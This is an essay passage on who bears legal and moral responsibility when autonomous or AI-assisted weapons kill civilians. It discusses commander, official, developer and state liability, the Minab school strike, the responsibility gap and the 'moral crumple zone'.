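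Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, call this problem temporal displacement. Writing about cyber weapons, they argue that a commander can authorise a weapon and later deny knowing about its particular actions. The weapon may act too fast to give any warning before it does harm. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, knowing what the weapon could do would not be enough to hold the commander responsible, and they doubt that the Rome Statute's broader test solves the problem. Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, go further and say that the "should have known" standard becomes impossible for commanders to meet.

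Criminal law rarely requires people to know who their victims will be, so a commander who authorises a mission in January may be responsible for an attack on a particular aircraft in April without having known about that aircraft. Similarly, someone who leaves a bomb in a station with a three-month timer is guilty of murder if it kills someone, even without knowing who would be on the platform. The hard question is whether the commander knew enough about the risk, and a long mission can make that risk easier to foresee. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a civilian aircraft each day, the chance over 90 days is roughly 1 in 110. A commander who authorises all 90 days at once should consider the 90-day risk.

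Buchan and Tsagourias also regard the commander's duty to control a weapon as continuing after activation. Between January and April, the commander could have checked new flight routes, read fault reports from other units and recalled the weapon. If the commander had no way to recall it, the commander was at fault for releasing it. They argue that reasonable commanders would not use a weapon when they cannot control it or reliably predict how it will act. This answers much of the objection, but not the case in which a well-tested weapon gives no sign of trouble until it attacks. In that case, the commander may have committed no crime.

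Other scholars would hold officials responsible for decisions made before a weapon reaches the commander. Corn (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, argues that field commanders train soldiers and shape their judgment, but can do little to change an autonomous weapon's software. Corn would therefore make the officials who buy and field a weapon criminally responsible for failures they should have foreseen. Jenks and Roff similarly want acquisition officials, not the commander, to be liable if an approved weapon's violation was objectively foreseeable.

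Such a rule would give officials a strong reason to insist on good tests, but it would require a change in the law because procurement officials do not usually command anyone. They may also have approved the weapon in peacetime, and war crimes require an armed conflict. Ford reports that two legal scholars, Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, found no war crimes case in which a court held someone liable for acts before the conflict began. The rule should not excuse a commander who takes a weapon approved for empty sea and uses it beside an airport.

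### The responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible even if none of its officers has committed a crime. Under rules drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body that develops and codifies international law, the acts of a state's armed forces count as acts of the state. This is true even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. As Malik and colleagues point out, it makes little difference that a machine carried out the attack if the armed forces chose to use it.

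The state's responsibility is also broader than that of any individual. Bo and colleagues note that it covers omissions, such as failing to review whether a new weapon is lawful, and that a state may be responsible for supplying weapons to another state knowing they will be misused. But a state is responsible only if there is a breach of international law. If the escort destroyed the civilian plane because the Air Force had neglected a feasible precaution, the United States would be responsible. If everyone had taken every feasible precaution and the aircraft still failed, there might be no breach, though lawyers disagree about when such a failure counts as one.

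A state may agree to pay compensation without admitting that it broke the law. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died when the *Vincennes* shot down their airliner. Families usually cannot force such a payment through American courts, because the law that allows people to sue the government for negligence excludes claims arising from combat in wartime.

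Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed that states pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even if no individual is at fault. She calls these violations "war torts", after tort law, the branch of civil law that compensates people for injuries. Victims would not have to wait for prosecutors to prove that someone had a guilty mind.

War torts could also encourage states to make weapons safer. Suppose a state had to pay $5 million for each civilian death, and its escorts flew 20,000 sorties a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying an airliner with 150 people aboard. It would pay an average of $15 million a year. A $10 million software fix that halved the risk would save $7.5 million a year and pay for itself in 16 months.

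The main obstacle to compensation is that states would have to agree to be sued, or at least to pay, and those with the most autonomous weapons stand to pay the most. Victims would also need evidence that a machine had attacked them, and the state would hold most of that evidence and could classify it. A rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense. Compensation should therefore not replace prosecuting a commander who ignored a warning, but it would help families in the many cases where no prosecutor could prove a crime.

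## Investigating a bad outcome and dividing the blame

After an escort aircraft destroys a civilian plane, most of the evidence that prosecutors and bereaved families need is data stored in the aircraft or on computers belonging to the armed forces and the manufacturer. Investigators can prove little about anyone's conduct unless the right data were recorded and kept.

### What an inquiry needs to collect

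In the second mission of the escort example, the aircraft fires on a small civilian plane and the pilot's abort order arrives a second too late. Investigators would need at least:

- sensor data from both escorts and the fighter, in the detail in which the software received them;
- the exact software version, including the network's trained settings and anything the ground crew loaded for that flight;
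- target-selection data, meaning every contact the software considered, how it classified each one and when it made a missile ready;
- a recording of the pilot's display, with each command the pilot sent and the time it reached the escort;
- the orders in force, including changes by radio and any warning about earlier turns.

The display recording matters because software may log that it "notified the pilot" when it only turned a small symbol from white to amber.

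The fighter's and escort's clocks also have to agree. Suppose the pilot sent the abort order 11 seconds after the escort turned, and the escort ignored it and fired a second later. If the fighter's clock runs two seconds ahead of the escort's, the logs will put the order at 13 seconds, after the shot, and the pilot will seem to have been too slow when the escort was at fault.

Recorders save space by leaving out some of the data. If the software examines 30 radar pictures a second and the recorder keeps every tenth, a false contact that lasted for two pictures may have caused the turn but has only a 20% chance of appearing in the recording.

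Senator Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would require weapons to keep records of "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" in enough detail for reviewers to check afterwards whether people could exercise ultimate responsibility. The bill does not mention the software version, the display or the orders in force, all of which reviewers would need to judge an operator's actions fairly. It also sets no period for keeping the records and gives outsiders no right to see them.

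This duty too applies only as far as practicable, and a manufacturer could argue that nobody can record a neural network's decision logic in a readable form. But keeping an exact copy of the network is practicable, and engineers could use it to run the incident again.

### What a replay can show

Engineers can replay an incident by feeding the recorded sensor data into the same software version. If the simulated escort again turns and readies a missile, a temporary hardware fault becomes an unlikely explanation, and the engineers can change one thing at a time to look for the cause. They can also send the simulated abort order a few seconds earlier to see whether it would have stopped the launch, which could matter a great deal in deciding how much to blame the pilot.

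A replay in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. The result may depend on which of two radar signals arrives first, and they may arrive only a few thousandths of a second apart. If the fault appears in one replay out of 50, engineers who run 100 replays still have a 13% chance of never seeing it (0.98¹⁰⁰), so they should not conclude from its absence that the pilot imagined the turn.

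Recorded data also become less useful once the simulated aircraft behaves differently from the real one. If the previous software version keeps the simulated aircraft in formation after the real one left, its radar would point somewhere else, and nobody recorded what it would have detected there. Engineers have to generate the missing data with a simulation.

A replay of the software cannot show what the pilot would have done with a clearer display. Investigators could put other pilots in a simulator, but those pilots would probably guess that something was about to go wrong.

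### When the cause stays unknown

Even complete records may not show why an opaque network fired. Suppose replays show that the escort would have held its fire if it had been running version 4.1, if it had received no data from the other escort, or if the civilian plane had been 500 metres higher. The software version, the data and the plane's altitude are then all causes, in the sense that changing any one of them would have saved the plane. With software that people wrote line by line, engineers could look for the instruction that departs from the specification and call that the fault. A trained network has no such instruction, and usually nobody has written a description of a hostile aircraft precise enough to check the network against.

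Investigators might end up with two explanations that fit every replay. The network may treat anything descending towards the fighter as an attacker, which would suggest that the developer trained it on too few civilian aircraft. Or it may fail only where two airways cross, and the commander chose to use it at such a crossing, where nobody had tested it. Further tests could tell these two explanations apart, but dozens of others may fit just as well.

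Bo and colleagues expect opaque AI to make evidence about an incident harder to collect and assess, while digital logs might make it easier to trace conduct to a particular person. Investigators might use a log to establish to the second when the commander opened the pilot's warning, but never learn why the network fired.

When investigators can't explain why an aircraft fired, the developer is better protected from blame than the commander. A commander who sends up a suspect aircraft before a simple check is careless, whatever later made it fire. But showing that a careful company would have built the network differently usually requires some idea of what was wrong with it.

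### The strike on the Minab school

The most important recent inquiry into AI and a mistaken attack concerns software that advised on targets, not a weapon that acted alone. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

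The physical evidence strongly suggests that the United States carried out the attack. ProPublica describes a video, authenticated by the research group Bellingcat, of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school. Iranian state media also showed Tomahawk fragments from the site, and no other party to the war is known to have these missiles. The Intercept reported that a preliminary American military inquiry found that US forces had carried out the attack. CBS News reported an early assessment that US forces had not intentionally targeted a school and might have relied on old intelligence.

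The government has been reluctant to say this openly. In late June, President Trump said, "I don't think it was us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newsletter *Narativ* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

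The most widely reported explanation is an outdated record. The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* explains that the school shared a block with buildings of the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that its site had once been part of the base. According to Just Security, the preliminary inquiry attributed the strike to Defense Intelligence Agency target data that nobody had updated.

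AI's contribution is much less certain. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also proposed which unit should strike a target and with what munitions (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, Maven recommended the school site for attack on the first day because military records still labelled it a Revolutionary Guard facility. The sources also say that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the strike.

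Other sources blame people, as the title of Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* suggests. Officials have also said that the error is unlikely to have started in an AI system, according to Just Security. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people could have left the wrong label in the database, Maven could have passed it on, and other people could have accepted it because it came from Maven.

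Several reports allege that there were warnings:

- A letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the site's classification as early as 2019, yet the military kept revalidating it as a target.
- According to The Decoder, the military missed a note saying that the site was a school.
- CNN's sources said that officials ignored repeated alerts to check old intelligence again, for reasons of "expediency". The alerts were built into the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

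In CNN's account, people overrode the software, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias. If Bloomberg's account is also correct, staff trusted the targets the computer generated but ignored its prompts for more work.

The pace of the campaign is a weak excuse. Just Security quotes a sworn statement in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Maven had helped send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Checking each target against recent satellite images for half an hour would have taken 1,000 hours, which about 31 people working eight-hour shifts could have completed in those four days. They could also have started earlier, since the target data were years old. Semafor writes that human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last day or two, but that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a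 comparison of current satellite images with older ones. The comparison would have revealed new walls and a separate entrance.

Civilian-harm specialists might have noticed the mistake, but Bloomberg reported that none assessed the site. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent such mistakes, and Hegseth drastically reduced it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Kelly's bill would create a new office inside the defense secretary's office to prevent harm and coordinate investigations.

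In its published findings, the UN mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, as Kyle Anzalone reports in *UN Report* (2026). It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, though news reports differ about which one. EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack", and Anzalone quotes "launching an indiscriminate attack". The mission is not a court, and its standard of proof is well below what a conviction requires. Its finding that the United States aimed at the school is also compatible with the early American assessment, because an attacker can aim at a building while wrongly believing that soldiers are using it. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News'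 *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The Pentagon's own investigation still appears to be unpublished. Officials sensibly assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, which carried out the strike. But lawmakers say that the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since (Egypt Independent). Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. Until the report comes out, most of what the public knows about Maven's role comes from anonymous sources who may have had reason to blame the software or protect it.

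Congress returned to the subject on 16 September, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). Witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other organisations warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Minab supports this warning better than the one about speed in Oliverio's title. If the reports are right, people approved the target several times over a period of years, relying each time on the same old label.

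Central Command has since tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Whether this helps depends on which sources the AI checks. A program that compares a target with current public maps could have found the school, but one that checks only the military's own database would probably have approved the target again.

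### The responsibility gap

So many people handled the Minab target that an inquiry could have trouble deciding whom to blame. Some philosophers fear that with a truly autonomous weapon, there would be no one to blame. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in 2004. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does because one of them can predict and control it. But a machine that learns may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or can foresee. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm they do.

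Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Waging war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer is not responsible for what an autonomous weapon does if its users knew it might act unpredictably.
3. The commander is not responsible if the weapon chose the target itself.
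4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody else is a better candidate.
6. Therefore, using such a weapon is unjust.

Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for an adult to control fully but understands too little to be blamed. The comparison also supports the opposing view, that whoever deploys the weapon can be held responsible, because people do blame an adult who gives a child a rifle.

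Almost everyone accepts that the machine cannot be held accountable. An air force could delete the escort's software, but the software would not suffer and the families would have little reason to feel that justice had been done. The UN expert group has agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines and inferred that people must keep it, but that rule does not identify who is responsible.

The premise about the programmer is true only if the programmer looked for faults and disclosed them, for example by telling the air force that the network confuses small planes with missiles. A developer who hides that fault, or never looks for it, leaves the air force without the knowledge it needs to decide. Matthias was thinking of machines that keep learning in use, but the escort's software stays the same between updates, so its developer can test the exact version that will fly.

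The commander's share of the blame is the hardest to decide. Sparrow recognises that officers already take responsibility for weapons that miss, but thinks this becomes less fair as a weapon makes more of its own choices. The usual reply is that the commander still decides whether to run the risk. Someone who releases a bear into a playground is to blame for the attack even though they don't choose which child it attacks.

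The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argued in 2023 that critics overstate the gap, as Spadaro notes, and there are good grounds for agreeing. People who knowingly accept a weapon's risks are responsible for doing so, which covers most of the cases that worry the critics, such as poor testing or a commander who ignores a warning. Human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without anyone committing a crime, as at the hospital in Kunduz, so requiring a guilty person for every death in war would rule out human armies too.

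A gap in blame remains when everyone has taken proper care. For example, a well-tested escort might attack a plane because of a wing coating that nobody could have foreseen. In 2016 the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared such cases to engineering. No bridge can withstand every possible flood, so engineers build to an agreed tolerance, and if a worse flood comes, there may be nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller think weapons can be acceptable on similar terms.

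This seems right about blame, but people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the passengers in a civilian plane gain nothing from the escort. They are owed more than an assurance that the failure rate was within limits. Someone should have to explain to the families why the risk was worth taking, and the state should compensate them. Both can be done without finding anyone guilty, so the remaining responsibility gap is a weaker reason to ban these weapons than Sparrow thought, though it is a good reason to decide in advance who will give the explanation.

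### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about nearly the opposite outcome, in which an inquiry finds someone to blame too easily. Her 2019 article describes a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the machine, and this protects the machine and its makers.

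The pilot in the escort example could easily be blamed for the loss. The logs record an abort order 13 seconds after the turn, and the aircraft needed only 12 to fire, so "operator error" is an easy conclusion. But about one in six of this pilot's responses takes 13 seconds or longer. Another pilot of the same ability might have saved the plane that day and lost one the next. The people who designed a safeguard with one second to spare made a worse mistake than the pilot did.

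The death of Elaine Herzberg is the best-known test of Elish's idea. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

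The software detected an unavoidable collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before acting on such an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the software was driving. A few months earlier, the company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

Investigators said the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone for much of the journey and looked up about a second before the impact. The board named this distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and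 received three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly fits the moral crumple zone. Investigators thought that an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid her or at least slow down. So unlike a pilot who watches the display and reacts a second late, Vasquez had real control and failed to use it. But Uber had given one person a long, dull task that people are known to do badly, and had disabled the automatic braking that might have compensated for a driver's lapses. Punishing Vasquez was defensible, but it is much harder to defend the fact that she was the only one to face criminal punishment.

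In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, one of them a Tornado. American investigators cleared the crew who destroyed the Tornado of negligence, and nobody appears to have faced a court martial over either shootdown. Sparing the crew was fair, given how the army had trained them. But the inquiries also criticised earlier decisions, and the identifiable people who made those decisions do not seem to have been held accountable.

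The inquiries spread the fault over so many offices that no one person bore much of it. This was not a responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, because nothing about the machine prevented anyone from holding the earlier decision-makers responsible. A force that wants to avoid both results has to decide how to trace responsibility up the chain without stopping at the first person who touched a control.

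### Three ways to divide responsibility

Investigators could assign responsibility according to who had control, what each person knew, or who accepted the risk. To compare these approaches, suppose again that the pilot reported the first turn and the commander sent the armed escorts up the next morning, before anyone had checked whether they could fire without a designation.

Blame may also fall on the official who cleared the software for use and on its developer. The official had received a test report that described three similar turns, but did not read that part. The official was not necessarily one of the Pentagon's senior reviewers, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from their review. The developer never heard about the turns. It could have fitted a separate lock to prevent launches without a designation, but the contract did not require one.

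| Person | By control | By knowledge | By acceptance of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Low: could stop about 69% of such shots | High, but passed it on | Low: flew under orders |
| Commander | High: could have disarmed the escorts | High: had read the warning | High: ordered the flight |
| Approving official | High: could have refused or demanded a lock | Should have known | High: signed the clearance |
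| Developer | High: could have fitted the lock | Low: had not heard of the turns | Unclear: depends on the contract |

Under the **control** rule, people answer for what they could have prevented. This protects the pilot, who would sometimes have been too late even when trying hard. It also makes the developer answerable, because the developer's lock would have worked whatever made the network fire. But nearly everyone earlier in the chain could have prevented nearly anything. The engineer who chose the radar, for example, could have chosen another. The rule therefore needs some limit based on what people had reason to consider.

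A rule based on what people knew supplies that limit, but it rewards ignorance unless it also covers what they should have found out. The official had a written record of the three turns and should not be blamed less for failing to read it. The developer's case is harder to decide because it did not know about these turns. But any company that builds an armed aircraft around an opaque network knows that the network may do something unexpected, and a lock is a precaution against behavior the company cannot predict.

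If blame depended only on knowledge, noticing the first turn would make the pilot more blameworthy, and colleagues would learn not to look too closely. The rule works only if people who pass a warning to someone able to act on it have largely met their responsibility. The same applies to the analyst who reportedly questioned the Minab target in 2019. The analyst may have known more than anyone who approved the strike, but apparently had no power to remove the site from the list.

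The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This agreement would close the responsibility gap and give that person a strong reason to read the test report. In the example, it would make the official and the commander responsible even if engineers never found the cause of the shot.

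Consenting gives an official a duty to explain and perhaps to resign, but it does not make the official guilty. If the official had read everything and insisted on a lock, and the lock then failed for a reason nobody could foresee, imprisoning the official would be as unjust as punishing the pilot. An armed force might also get a junior officer to sign, making that officer a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The people in the civilian plane never accepted the risk, so an agreement among the people who put them in danger cannot settle what they are owed.

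The rules differ most on how much to blame the developer. They all blame the commander, who knew about the turn, could have disarmed the escorts and chose to send them up armed. The best way to combine the rules is to base blame on both control and knowledge, and to use acceptance of risk to decide who must explain the outcome in public. On that basis, the commander deserves most of the blame. The official deserves a good deal for clearing an aircraft on the basis of an unread report, and the developer deserves some for leaving out a safeguard that would have been easy to add. The pilot deserves very little, having reported the turn and tried to stop the shot.

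These judgments of blame do not have to add up to 100%, because the commander's recklessness does not make the official any less careless. A court dividing compensation does need shares, since the families should be paid only once. Inquiries that treat blame as a fixed amount encourage each person to shift some of it onto others, and the pilot is usually the easiest person to blame.

Bo and colleagues urge states to work out who should do what, and when, in the use of these weapons. For the escorts, an air force could name before the first flight who is responsible for each of the test report, the software clearance, the mission order and the abort. Each person named would need the authority and the information to do the job. Somebody outside the chain of command should check that they have both, because otherwise the hardest duties will tend to go to the people least able to refuse them.
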